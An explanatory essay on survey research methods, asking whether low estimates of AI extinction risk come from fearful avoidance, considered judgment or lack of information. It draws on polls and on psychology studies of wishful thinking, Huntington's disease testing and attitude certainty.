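# Telling avoidance-driven low risk estimates apart from confident low expectations

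## What a low risk estimate can mean

Surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) often ask for the probability that it will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The answers vary enormously, even among specialists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who believes it is effectively zero. Some people who worry about the danger say that others give low answers because a higher number would be too frightening to think about. That may be true of some respondents, but it is impossible to tell which ones from their answers alone.

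Suppose two people tick "under 1%" on a question about extinction. One read an alarming article last year, felt dread, has avoided the subject since, and ticks the lowest box quickly. The other has read the case for worry and thinks governments would clamp down after the early accidents, long before anyone's survival was at stake. Their identical answers can't be used to tell them apart. A larger sample doesn't help, because a thousand answers of "under 1%" could come from any mix of frightened and calm people.

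### Three kinds of low estimate

An avoidance-driven low estimate is a low stated probability that is low because a higher one would be distressing to hold or think about. If the distress went away, the number would rise. The distress need not concern death. A researcher may find it painful to think that a life's work is dangerous, and a manager may not want to lose the future that a career in AI seems to promise. (A manager who privately believes in the danger and gives a low figure to protect the company is a different case: the estimate is insincere, and anonymity is the usual remedy.)

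A confident low expectation is a low stated probability that reflects what the person believes after considering the matter. Like an avoidance-driven estimate, it may be right or wrong, because the term describes only how the person arrived at the number. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives clear examples. In April and May 2023, eleven "AI skeptics" took part in a structured exchange with a group of concerned participants, so their low estimates did not come from a refusal to discuss the subject. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

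Many people have never thought about the question. If they give a low estimate without having met the arguments or formed a view, the estimate is uninformed rather than avoidant. Such a person may write 1% because it seems like a suitable number for something out of a film. AI experts can be uninformed too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that many experts highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

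Uninformed estimates should change when people hear the arguments, and a little evidence suggests that they do. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard. The speaker was Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Of the 15 attendees who had previously heard only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its median estimate was around 50% beforehand. Few attendees started with low estimates, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

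Uninformed respondents are hard to identify in an ordinary survey. The Existential Risk Observatory, which has tracked public awareness since December 2022, asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and counts as unaware anyone who does not mention AI or something similar. The open question avoids suggesting AI to respondents, but someone who knows the arguments well and rejects them would also leave it off the list and be counted as unaware.

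A person's low estimate can come partly from avoidance and partly from reasoning. Someone might read a few articles, find a sensible objection, feel relieved, and stop reading. The objection and the relief both contribute to the final estimate, and the person may be unable to say how much each contributes. Asking how much avoidance has lowered an estimate is therefore often better than asking whether the respondent is "in denial".

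### The claim that low estimates are denial

The claim has both popular and academic versions. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, gives the popular version in its guide *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. In PauseAI's account, most people believe that technology is easy to control, that competent people are in charge, and that they and their children will grow old. A scientist's warning about extinction conflicts with these beliefs, and people relieve the discomfort by finding another explanation for the warning, such as that AI companies are trying to attract investment or that the worriers belong to a cult. PauseAI holds that these explanations appeal mainly because they are comforting. It adds that people cope with the thought of their own death through denial and compartmentalization (keeping an unwelcome thought separate from the rest of their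 thinking).

PauseAI argues partly by analogy. It cites a figure of about 80% for the share of people who show "normalcy bias" in disasters, meaning that they act as if life will continue as usual, and it gives the example of office workers who shut down their computers before leaving the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001. In these cases people were reacting slowly to a danger already present, rather than estimating a probability, and confusion would explain the delay as well as dread would.

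Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, provides better evidence in a first-hand report of avoidance. Asked why he had taken so long to heed the warnings, he said, "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it." But this is one man's recollection after he changed his mind, and the discomfort he describes had more to do with his ego and his work than with dying. Accounts like his also cannot show how common avoidance is, because people who examined the arguments and remained unpersuaded have no change of mind to recall.

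PauseAI also lists obstacles to belief that don't require denial. It notes that every past prediction of the end of the world has failed and that most new technologies have done more good than harm. A skeptic could offer both points as arguments, and an estimate based on them is a considered one, even though the arguments may be poor. Someone who treats every objection as a symptom of fear can't tell a calm skeptic from a frightened one.

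In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) use the term "mortality avoidance", an idea they take from terror management theory. According to this psychological theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people respond by defending their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that the public will notice a stark message about extinction and then dismiss it. They suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging" with such a message.

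In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 people in the United States messages about AI, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. The 18 messages covered six themes. Those about jobs and children scored best, and those about existential risk scored worst overall. No respondent gave a probability, and the team did not measure whether people tended to avoid the subject. A person might reject an extinction message because it is frightening, seems false or seems remote. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low scores to remoteness, because the messages offered no immediate personal stake. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also scored better than those about existential risk, which is hard to explain if people were rejecting messages because they were about death.

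The same paper lists two other barriers: people's poor grasp of exponential growth and their difficulty engaging with things outside their own experience. Either could make someone's estimate too low even if they are not avoiding anything. For now, the claim that low estimates of AI risk reflect denial rests on theory, analogy and a few personal accounts. Most experiments on whether fear can lower a risk estimate come from health research.

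### How common low estimates are

Low answers are common among the public, but they are not the norm. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, a survey named after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, asked American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The estimated median for the population was 15% and the mean was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%. A separate model estimated that 13% would answer exactly zero. The format of the question matters a good deal. When an earlier survey by the same team offered a verbal scale, an estimated 66% of the population chose "not at all likely".

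The public looked more worried in September 2026, when the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults for Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The remaining 37% gave lower answers or were undecided. If most people react to the idea with denial, as PauseAI suggests, the denial no longer keeps most people's answers low. In the same poll, 26% thought AI leaders' warnings of human extinction were marketing, which is one of the explanations PauseAI regards as comforting, while about half thought the warnings were sincere. Some of that 26% may hold this view because it soothes them, and others may just distrust companies.

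People can also avoid thinking about a threat they consider likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, 27% of whom said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% of the sample named AI as one of their top two issues. Most of those who expected extinction therefore did not name AI as a top issue, perhaps because of avoidance, resignation or more pressing concerns such as bills. Looking for avoidance only among people who give low estimates would miss any avoidance in this group.

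Estimates below 1% for near dates are not unusual among specialists. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert put it at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if progress is rapid. Extinction is a much more extreme outcome, so a consistent forecaster's figures for it should be no higher. Some panelists wrote that they doubted a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. A confident low estimate should come with a reason of this kind. Because the estimates differ so much between the two scenarios, a bare "under 1%" is ambiguous and may reflect a belief that AI will progress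 slowly, with no particular view about how dangerous fast progress would be.

### What makes an indicator useful

To tell these groups apart, a researcher needs an indicator in addition to the low estimate itself. An indicator is an answer, behavior or reaction that should be more common in one group than in the others. Nearly all avoidant respondents might report feeling calm about AI, but if nearly all confident ones did too, a report of calm wouldn't help distinguish them.

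The likelihood ratio of an indicator is how many times more common it is among avoidant respondents than among other low estimators, including both confident and uninformed people. A ratio of 1 means the indicator carries no information. An answer of "don't know" might separate avoidant respondents from confident ones quite well and still fail in practice, because people who have never considered the question say "don't know" too. One partial remedy is to ask respondents how much they had already heard about the arguments, as Kestin and Soares did.

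Some of the proposed indicators come from psychology. In research on coping, a repressor is a person who reports low anxiety but scores high on a defensiveness scale. Information avoidance means choosing not to learn available information, and psychologists often measure it with a short questionnaire. A mortality prime is a task that makes people think of their own death before they answer other questions. Self-affirmation is a short exercise, such as writing about a cherished value, meant to reduce people's need to defend themselves against threatening information.

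The predictions below are based on the definitions of the three kinds, not yet on evidence. The predictions for avoidant respondents are the least certain, because a person can avoid a thought either by sounding sure or by declining to answer.

| Indicator | Avoidant respondent | Confident respondent | Uninformed respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Very high, to close the subject, or very low | High | Low |
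| Range around the number | Resists naming a worse case | Gives a range and can defend its upper end | Wide or arbitrary |
| Don't-know answer, refusal or dropping out | More likely as the questions become more vivid | Rare | "Don't know" is common; refusal is rare |
| Reasons given | Brief, shifting, or aimed at the people who warn | Specific, and stable when asked again | Few or none |
| Response to counterarguments | Dismisses them or changes the subject | Answers them; may adjust a little | Often changes the estimate |
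| Anxiety and defensiveness scales | Anxious about the topic, or a repressor | Low anxiety, ordinary defensiveness | Ordinary scores on both |
| Information avoidance | Prefers not to learn more | Willing, though perhaps bored | Willing or indifferent |
| Mortality prime or stronger threat | Estimate stays low or falls further | Little change unless the threat brings new evidence | May rise if the threat is news |
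| Reassurance, such as self-affirmation | Estimate rises | Little change | Little change |

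## Whether fear can lower an estimate at all

The claim that denial lowers estimates of AI risk assumes that fear can make people judge a danger less likely. Fear could instead raise their estimates, because frightened people also dwell on the worst case, and picturing an outcome can make it seem more probable. A good test would make people afraid of one of two possible outcomes, chosen by the researcher, and check whether they then judged it less likely than they should. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five such experiments with 1,714 participants.

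### Electric shocks and striped patches

In the first experiment, 60 people came to a laboratory at the University of Amsterdam. On each trial, a striped patch flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and the participant had to say whether it tilted left or right. After one of the tilts, the participant had a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock during a wait of up to eight seconds. The other tilt never led to a shock. Participants knew which tilt was dangerous and that their answers had no effect on the shocks. They could earn money for correct answers, so the best strategy was to report the tilt as accurately as possible.

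A participant who wanted to feel calmer during the wait could manage it by believing that the safe tilt had appeared. That belief would produce extra correct answers when the safe tilt really had appeared and extra mistakes when it had not. Engelmann and colleagues therefore measured wishful thinking, in percentage points, as:

accuracy on no-shock patterns − accuracy on shock patterns

Suppose someone sees the tilt clearly on 40% of trials and guesses on the other 60%. If they guess each tilt equally often, they score 70% on both kinds of pattern. If six in ten of their guesses favor the safe tilt, they score 76% on no-shock patterns and 64% on shock patterns, and wishful thinking is the difference, 12 points. The researchers varied which tilt signaled a shock, so a habit of answering "left" would cancel out.

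The other four experiments ran online and replaced the shock with a loss of money.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Threat | Wishful thinking (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Majority color among 100 dots | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
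| 5, loss version | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.50 | about 14 |
| 5, gain version | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Missing a gain of £0.50 | about −5 |

Across the first four experiments, participants identified 78.1% of the safe patterns and 69.8% of the threatening ones, an average gap of 8.3 points.

The results fit poorly with the idea that fear simply distracted people. Distraction should lower accuracy overall, but in the dot experiment average accuracy was almost the same with and without the threat of a loss. (In Experiment 2 it was 2.7 points lower with the threat.) Distraction should also do the most harm when the dangerous pattern is easy to recognize, but the gap was largest for patterns that were hard to recognize. Wishful thinking also did not seem to depend on participants feeling, against their instructions, that answering "safe" would keep them safe. In a check after Experiments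 2 to 4, 81% correctly said that their answers had not caused the losses. Their wishful thinking averaged 8.3 points, not significantly different from the 9.7 points among everyone else.

Most of this evidence comes from people choosing between two answers, whereas respondents to surveys about AI usually give a probability. Only the first experiment collected probabilities. Participants stated how confident they were in each answer, under a payment rule that rewarded honesty, and these ratings shifted about as much as the answers did. On average, they put the chance that they had just seen a shock pattern at 48.6%, when the true figure was 50%, so fear lowered the stated probability by less than a point and a half. The effect would have to be far larger to turn the American public's median estimate of extinction risk, 15%, into an answer of "under 1%".

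### When the effect grows and when it disappears

Wishful thinking was stronger when the evidence was more ambiguous. In the shock experiment it was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest. The same tendency appeared in all of the first four experiments, even though they varied the difficulty in different ways. Few questions are more ambiguous than the chance of human extinction from AI, so a frightened respondent could easily settle on a comfortable number. But calm people can also reach low numbers in good faith when the evidence is ambiguous, so ambiguity can't help identify who is avoiding the danger. A researcher could ask about the danger in both vague and precise terms, expecting avoidance to lower estimates more on the vague version. However, the extra detail would also inform people who knew little about the subject, and their estimates would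 move too.

The effect disappeared when participants stood to gain the money instead of losing it. In Experiment 5, half the participants started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever the bad pattern appeared. The others started with nothing and gained £0.50 whenever the good pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to end up with £8. The loss group reported more anxiety and showed about 14 points of wishful thinking, while the gain group leaned about 5 points toward pessimism. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that some people in the gain group were hedging by answering "no gain", so that if they were right, the accuracy bonus would partly offset their disappointment.

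This difference is a reason to ask people about hoped-for outcomes as well as feared ones. Someone who gives under 1% both to extinction and to AI curing most diseases probably expects little from AI in general, so avoidance is a poor explanation for their low extinction estimate. It is harder to interpret the answers of someone who expects the cures but rules out extinction. They may be avoiding a frightening thought, or they may have sound reasons to think that AI will be both powerful and controllable.

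Participants also differed consistently in how wishful their thinking was. When the researchers split each participant's trials in half, wishful thinking in the two halves correlated at about 0.5. Most participants showed some wishful thinking, but some showed the reverse. Researchers could perhaps give survey respondents a pattern task and see whether the more wishful ones report lower AI risk. However, a correlation of 0.5 is too weak to classify individuals with much confidence, and a tendency that persists within one task may not extend to other topics.

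The link with anxiety was weaker than the paper's title might suggest. In Experiments 2 and 4, each additional point on a five-point scale of anxiety about losing money was associated with about 1.6 more points of wishful thinking, significant only at the 10% level. The association was somewhat stronger when the researchers left out people who had found the instructions difficult. A general anxiety questionnaire did not significantly predict wishful thinking. There is good reason to expect an unclear result, because the relationship could run in either direction. If people differ mainly in how easily they become anxious, the anxious ones should show the most wishful thinking, but if they differ mainly in their talent for self-deception, the best self-deceivers should end up calm. A low anxiety score could therefore mean that the person was never afraid or that they had got rid of the fear.

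A bigger threat didn't produce a clearly bigger effect either. Raising the possible loss in Experiment 2 from £0.10 to £5 increased average anxiety from 3.39 to 4.15 on the five-point scale, but wishful thinking rose by only 2.7 points, which could have been chance. Most of the effect was already there with a possible loss of ten pence. That seems a weak reason to deceive oneself, so some participants may just have disliked choosing the answer that went with a loss.

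### Paying people to be accurate

Paying respondents for accuracy might seem a good way to expose avoidant people who give low estimates for comfort. The payment would give them a reason to face the evidence and raise their estimates, while confident respondents, who are already answering honestly, would not change theirs.

Engelmann and colleagues started from a model that makes this prediction. In it, a person weighs the comfort of a false belief against its costs, and the resulting amount of wishful thinking is

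W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here σ is how much the person minds anxiety, q is the chance of a shock after a shock pattern, Z is how bad the shock would be, and M is the prize for accuracy. Believing something other than what the evidence suggests takes mental effort, λ, which is greater when the evidence is clear. According to the formula, a larger prize should reduce wishful thinking and a worse threat should increase it.

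Larger prizes did not significantly reduce participants' wishful thinking. The researchers raised the prize from €1 to €20 in the first experiment, from £0.10 to £8 in the second and from £0.05 to £10 in the third. Participants took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, so they evidently cared about the money. In the second experiment, when a threatening pattern appeared and the large prize was on offer, wishful thinking cost them an expected £0.87, roughly ten minutes' pay on the platform where they were working.

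Effort could improve accuracy in the dot task, because participants had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. About 9% said they always counted, 38% sometimes did and 53% never did. Among those who sometimes counted, the larger prize reduced wishful thinking. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little wishful thinking. The larger prize seems to have worked by getting people to collect clearer evidence, which left them less room to deceive themselves. Engelmann and colleagues propose a revised model in which people can deceive themselves without penalty up to a limit set by the ambiguity of the evidence, but cannot go beyond it.

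Effort can't settle a question about extinction the way counting settles a question about dots. Hard work may give a respondent a better grasp of the arguments, but reasonable people who know them well still disagree enormously. An avoidant respondent could accept the payment, think for longer and arrive at the same comfortable number. If the estimate did rise, it would most likely be because the person had read something new, and uninformed respondents would do that too. A rise under payment may therefore be about equally likely in both groups, giving a likelihood ratio close to 1.

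Paying for accurate forecasts is also difficult when the question is about extinction. Suppose a survey firm promises to pay respondents in 2100, deducting more the further their forecasts were from what happened. If humanity is extinct, nobody collects, so respondents who care only about the money should consider only the futures in which humanity survives. In those futures an answer of zero earns the most, so the scheme would reward the answer it was meant to test. Paying people to match an expert panel avoids this problem, but it rewards them for guessing or looking up what the experts think.

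### People at risk of Huntington's disease

Laboratory threats are mild and brief. The best-known evidence on grave threats that people live with for years comes from Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder that usually appears in early middle age. A person with one affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the gene. A test can show whether they carry it, but there is no cure, and few people at risk take the test.

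Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used a study that followed 1,001 such people in the United States and Canada for about ten years. None had taken the test when they enrolled, and only about 7% took it during the study. At regular visits, participants stated their chance of carrying the gene on a scale from 0 to 100, and a clinician examined them for early signs of the disease. The researchers could therefore compare each person's estimate with a reasonably good figure for their actual chance, which no survey about AI can offer.

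People with few signs put their risk at about 40% on average, not far below the true figure. As the signs accumulated and the true risk approached 100%, the average estimate rose only to just over 50%. In the group that clinicians were at least 99% confident had the disease, the average estimate was 52%, and 11% said there was no chance that they carried the gene. Participants' retirement decisions were in line with their estimates. People who knew they were carriers were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they were not, but those who remained uncertain retired at the same rate as the non-carriers.

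Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which people choose the beliefs that make their lives go best. Believing they are healthy lets people look ahead with less worry for years, though it also leads to some bad decisions, and a test would take that comfortable belief away. This explanation fits most of the data, but other explanations do too. The clinicians did not tell participants what they had found, so participants had to notice their own symptoms. Oster and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated the true risk, and they also checked that the result did not come from people answering "50" by default.

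A more serious difficulty is that Huntington's disease can damage a person's ability to recognize that anything is wrong. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, cite research in which patients misjudged their own abilities but rated other people's accurately. In another study, of people who already knew they carried the gene, half of those who developed visible symptoms were unaware of them at first. This unawareness comes from the illness and doesn't require a wish to be healthy. Klinowski and Paulsen also note that the share of participants reporting zero risk was highest among those with the most visible symptoms. Under the model of chosen beliefs, that share should never rise as the danger becomes more obvious.

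Oster and colleagues anticipate a related objection, that the patients were merely confused. They observe that people with mild signs also failed to raise their estimates, and that confusion should not consistently lower estimates. But impaired awareness would lower them, and it can begin years before diagnosis. Since nobody can randomly assign people to fear the disease more or less, we cannot tell from the data how much of the error came from fear and how much from the disease itself.

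Respondents to a survey about AI don't have this neurological problem, but even if a low estimate were proved badly wrong, that would not show what motivated it.

### Evidence against a general bias

If people generally shade their forecasts toward what they want, low estimates of AI risk that come from avoidance would be one example. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) found little evidence that people do this. It reviewed experiments, mostly games of chance, in which researchers varied how desirable an outcome was and participants could not control it. In an early study, children drew from packs in which one card in ten had a picture. Almost half expected to draw a picture when it would win them a point, and none did when it would lose them one.

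Adults showed a smaller bias of the same kind. Across 12 samples, the odds that people would predict an outcome were 2.26 times as high when they wanted it as when they did not. But when researchers asked for a probability or a level of confidence, wanting the outcome made almost no difference, an average of 0.01 standard deviations across nine samples. In five samples with more realistic events, such as contests between teams, wanting an outcome raised its judged likelihood by 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect by convention.

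*The Desirability Bias In Predictions* proposes that people assess likelihoods realistically but lean toward the answer they want when a prediction feels arbitrary. This "biased guessing" could explain part of what Engelmann and colleagues observed, since their later experiments forced participants to choose between two answers, often after an unclear glimpse. The confidence ratings from the shock experiment suggest that biased guessing isn't the full explanation, but they came from only 60 people.

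The near-zero result may not apply directly to AI. A person who knows that half the cards are marked can work out the probability of drawing a marked one, but nobody can calculate the probability of extinction that way. Krizan and Windschitl also argue that people restrain their wishes when they expect the outcome to prove them right or wrong, and an AI respondent may not expect that for decades, if ever. Finally, most laboratory studies offered participants a prize rather than presenting a threat, and Experiment 5 suggests that this difference matters.

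Krizan and Windschitl's review also suggests that strong feelings can push estimates in either direction. It describes nine ways a desire might affect a forecast, five of which could make people more pessimistic. Someone who badly wants to avoid an outcome may notice every sign of it, rehearse it repeatedly or expect the worst to soften a later disappointment. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people overestimated the likelihood of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones. If fear raises some people's estimates of AI risk and lowers others', a survey could find no relation between fear and the average estimate even though fear affected many of the answers.

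Other research on optimism faces a statistical objection. In a common experiment, people estimate their own chance of suffering some misfortune, learn how often it happens to people in general, and then estimate again. They usually change their estimates more after good news than after bad. Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argue that this pattern is an artefact that perfectly rational people could produce.

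Suppose a woman thinks that 40% of people like her will be robbed but puts her own risk at 10%, because she lives in a safe area. She then learns that the true rate is 30%. This is good news for her, because robbery is rarer than she thought, but a researcher who compares 30% with her own 10% will record it as bad news. If she still believes that her odds are one-sixth of the average person's, she should lower her estimate to about 7%. The researcher will then count a correct revision as a failure to accept bad news.

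The probability scale can also make updating look optimistic. When most of the misfortunes are rare, people who start too high have further to move than people who start too low, so estimates change more on average after good news. Shah and colleagues ran five experiments, found no evidence of optimistic updating after applying several imperfect corrections, and concluded that no robust test of it yet existed.

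In *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, Garrett and Sharot (2017) dispute this. They point to two earlier studies that sorted news by participants' prior beliefs about the general rate, as Shah and colleagues recommend, and still found the bias. When they simulated participants who made their estimates at random, a list made up mostly of rare events, like the lists in two of Shah and colleagues' experiments, produced a false bias every time, while a balanced list did so in only 5% of runs. In their new study with a balanced list, the bias appeared for both good and bad events. One team has since reported the same asymmetry for events that were neither good nor bad, which would favor the view that the bias is an artefact, but *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (2023) reports a failure to replicate that result.

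Both sides agree that the scale can make people look biased when they aren't, especially when their estimates of AI risk are low. A person who starts at 1% can fall by only one point but can rise by 99. If a researcher compares how many points people move after reassuring and alarming evidence, a respondent near the bottom will seem to barely react to reassurance, whatever the reason for the low estimate.

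### From eight seconds to several decades

A participant waiting for a shock can't easily think about something else. The threat is to their own body and will be over within seconds, and they must answer at once. A catastrophe from AI might be decades away, and most people can avoid thinking about it by getting on with their day, so they may never need to persuade themselves that it is unlikely until they are asked in a survey. Engelmann and colleagues leave open whether wishful thinking changes with the length of the wait, so their results don't show whether it would last for years or fade once the fear was no longer immediate.

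Extinction would also happen to everyone. People facing an ordinary danger can accept that it is common and still believe they will escape it, and much of the research on optimism concerns this kind of personal exemption. Nobody can be exempt from human extinction, so an avoidant person has to doubt the event itself or its timing, which may be harder. A false belief about extinction does little harm to the person who holds it, though, because one citizen's estimate of AI risk has almost no effect on whether the catastrophe happens. By contrast, someone who wrongly expects to stay healthy may plan badly for retirement.

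The comparison of small and large losses doesn't support the idea that people who deceive themselves about ten pence must do so far more about the end of the world. A loss fifty times as large made people more anxious but not significantly more wishful. Experiments that make a disease sound more severe come closer to the question, but they also concern a personal risk.

In the 2022 working-paper version of the pattern study, Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues report that participants who showed more wishful thinking in the laboratory were somewhat more likely to believe in an afterlife. They found no correlation between wishful thinking and worries about climate change. The climate result is a small piece of evidence about a distant, shared danger, but it concerns worry rather than estimates of probability.

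## Stated confidence and the range around the number

Asking people who tick "under 1%" how sure they are takes seconds, and the answer seems to bear directly on whether they have thought about the danger or avoided thinking about it. But "sure" can refer to several things, so the survey question needs to specify which one.

### Probability, certainty and range

A survey can ask how likely an event is, how sure the respondent is of that estimate, and what range of probabilities the respondent finds plausible. DeMarree, Petty and colleagues (2020) explain the difference between the first two in *Documenting Individual Differences in the Propensity to Hold Attitudes With Certainty*. A student's prediction of scoring 90% on a test is one thought, and the student's moderate certainty about it is a second thought about the first. The two can vary independently, so a person can be very certain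 or doubtful of a prediction whether it is gloomy or cheerful.

Suppose Anna and Ben both put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1%. Anna is very sure and considers anything from 0.05% to 0.2% plausible. Ben is unsure and gives a range of 0 to 20%. Anna's answers fit together, since she doubts that anything she might learn would more than halve or double her estimate. Ben's are harder to reconcile. If 0.1% is his average over all the probabilities he finds plausible, he can give 20% at most a 1-in-200 chance of being right, because that alone would bring the average to 0.1%. If he gave it a one-in-ten chance, his overall estimate should be at least 2%.

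Ben has probably reported the figure that seemed most likely and left out the worse possibilities. He may have left them out because they were unpleasant to think about, but many calm people would make the same mistake, since few of us average over our doubts when we fill in a survey. Either way, the range shows that his 0.1% may understate the risk he believes there is. His "unsure" alone would not show this, because he could equally have been unsure whether the right figure was 0.1% or 0.01%.

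Respondents need to know what a range of probabilities means for something that can happen only once. One person may take it as the chance under slow and fast AI progress, and another as the spread of opinion among sensible people. For detecting avoidance, the most useful range is how far the person's own estimate might move. A researcher could ask, "If you spent a week studying the arguments on both sides, what are the lowest and highest estimates you might end up with?" Avoidant respondents will probably resist naming a high figure, though some might find it easier to be candid about a hypothetical week than about what they believe today.

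The width of a range is easy to misread near zero. A range of 0.01% to 1% looks precise because it is only about one percentage point wide, but its top is a hundred times its bottom. The ratio of top to bottom is a better measure, but it can't be calculated when the bottom is zero, which is where many people will put it. In those cases, the upper end is the most informative number.

### Are avoidant people less sure?

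The simple hypothesis is that avoidant respondents will be less sure of their low estimates than confident respondents are, because they have not examined the question and may suspect that a closer look would be unwelcome.

People's estimates of their risk of disease often predict poorly whether they will do anything about it, perhaps because surveys record the estimate but not how certain people are of it. DeMarree and colleagues review evidence that attitudes (likes and dislikes) predict behavior better and resist persuasion better when people hold them with certainty. If risk estimates work the same way, a low estimate held with little certainty should be easy to change by challenging it. But that would be true of uninformed respondents as well as avoidant ones.

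*A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) reports three experiments in which greater certainty made one-sided attitudes more resistant to persuasion and mixed attitudes less resistant. An avoidant person who feels torn between dreading a risk and dismissing it could therefore be certain and still easy to persuade. Surveys that measure certainty should also measure mixed feelings.

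Orom, Biddle and colleagues (2020), in *Causes and consequences of uncertainty about illness risk perceptions*, found that people tended to be uncertain when their risk estimates were too pessimistic, and concluded that they probably had some awareness of overestimating. This is evidence against the simple hypothesis, which requires people to be uncertain when their estimates are too low. The study also gives the hypothesis slight support, because people who were uncertain about their risk of heart disease did less to reduce it through exercise and diet. This could be a sign of avoidance, but it is also reasonable to make less effort against a risk you are unsure about.

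A more serious problem is that feeling threatened may make people more certain. In *Compensatory Conviction in the Face of Personal Uncertainty*, McGregor, Zanna and colleagues (2001) tested this idea in four studies, the first with 87 undergraduates. Some of the students wrote about an unresolved dilemma in their own lives, usually about a course, a career or a relationship, and the conflicting values behind each option. A comparison group wrote about a friend's dilemma. The students then picked the statements closest to their views on capital punishment and abortion, rated how firmly they held each view and how torn they felt, and estimated how many other people agreed with them.

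McGregor and colleagues combined these answers into an index of how much attitudes had "hardened". Students who had written about their own dilemma scored 0.46 on average, compared with −0.16 for those who had written about a friend's, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. A third group wrote about their own dilemma and then about how they had lived up to an important value. They scored −0.32, so the second exercise seems to have removed the need for extra conviction.

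The hardening also seemed to make people feel better. On a five-point scale of felt uncertainty, students who had written about their own dilemma averaged 2.3 if they had no chance to express their opinions afterward, and 1.8 if they did. The comparison group also averaged 1.8. If frightened people behave the same way when they answer questions about AI, some will have talked themselves out of their doubts before a survey measures their confidence.

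This experiment provides only limited evidence. It had about 17 students in each condition. The difference between the students' own dilemmas and their friends' was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. It would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold on a two-tailed test. The index also mixed certainty with other things. Conviction and the belief that others agreed were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07), and the results were stronger for the combined index than for any of its parts.

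In the second study, students who rated their personal values before giving their opinions showed no extra hardening. McGregor and colleagues had predicted this because they expected the values task to have already restored the students' sense of who they were. The prediction is sensible, but it shows how hard the theory would be to apply to a survey. A threatened person might look for certainty in a view about AI, in politics or in family life, and a question about only one of these could easily miss it. When students' opinions did harden, they became more certain about capital punishment and abortion rather than about the dilemma that had troubled them.

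High confidence can therefore come from an avoidant respondent who wants to close the subject or from a confident one who has worked through the arguments. Low confidence is also hard to interpret. A careful skeptic may think extinction is very unlikely but still say "not very sure", because the answer depends on what governments do or because knowledgeable people disagree. Skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration expressed some of this humility. A skeptic may also be quite sure that the risk is below 1% but have no idea whether it is 0.1% or 0.001%.

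Even if high confidence were more common among avoidant respondents, the likelihood ratio would depend on who else was in the sample. Suppose that half of avoidant people, half of confident people and a tenth of uninformed people say they are very sure. If confident people make up 80% of the other low estimators and uninformed people the rest, 42% of the others will be very sure, and the ratio is about 1.2. If uninformed people make up 80%, only 18% will be very sure, and the ratio rises to about 2.8. High confidence would then look like a fair sign of avoidance, even though it only separates people who have a view from people who don't.

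### Some people are sure of most things

How certain people say they are about AI partly reflects how certain they tend to be in general. DeMarree and colleagues asked people how certain they were of their attitudes toward a wide variety of topics, in five studies with a total of 106,050 participants. People who were certain about some topics tended to be certain about unrelated ones, and this tendency was fairly stable over time. The tendency also helped predict how certain people would be of attitudes they had just formed. Participants in the first study were not a random sample, because they had chosen to take a "confidence quiz" on the website of a popular book, but the later studies found the tendency among students too.

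The tendency was related to people's confidence in other kinds of judgment, but distinct from it. Earlier research had found that people who are confident in their answers to reasoning tests and general knowledge questions also tend to be confident in their probability estimates. Some respondents who say they are "very sure" about AI would probably say the same about next year's inflation rate.

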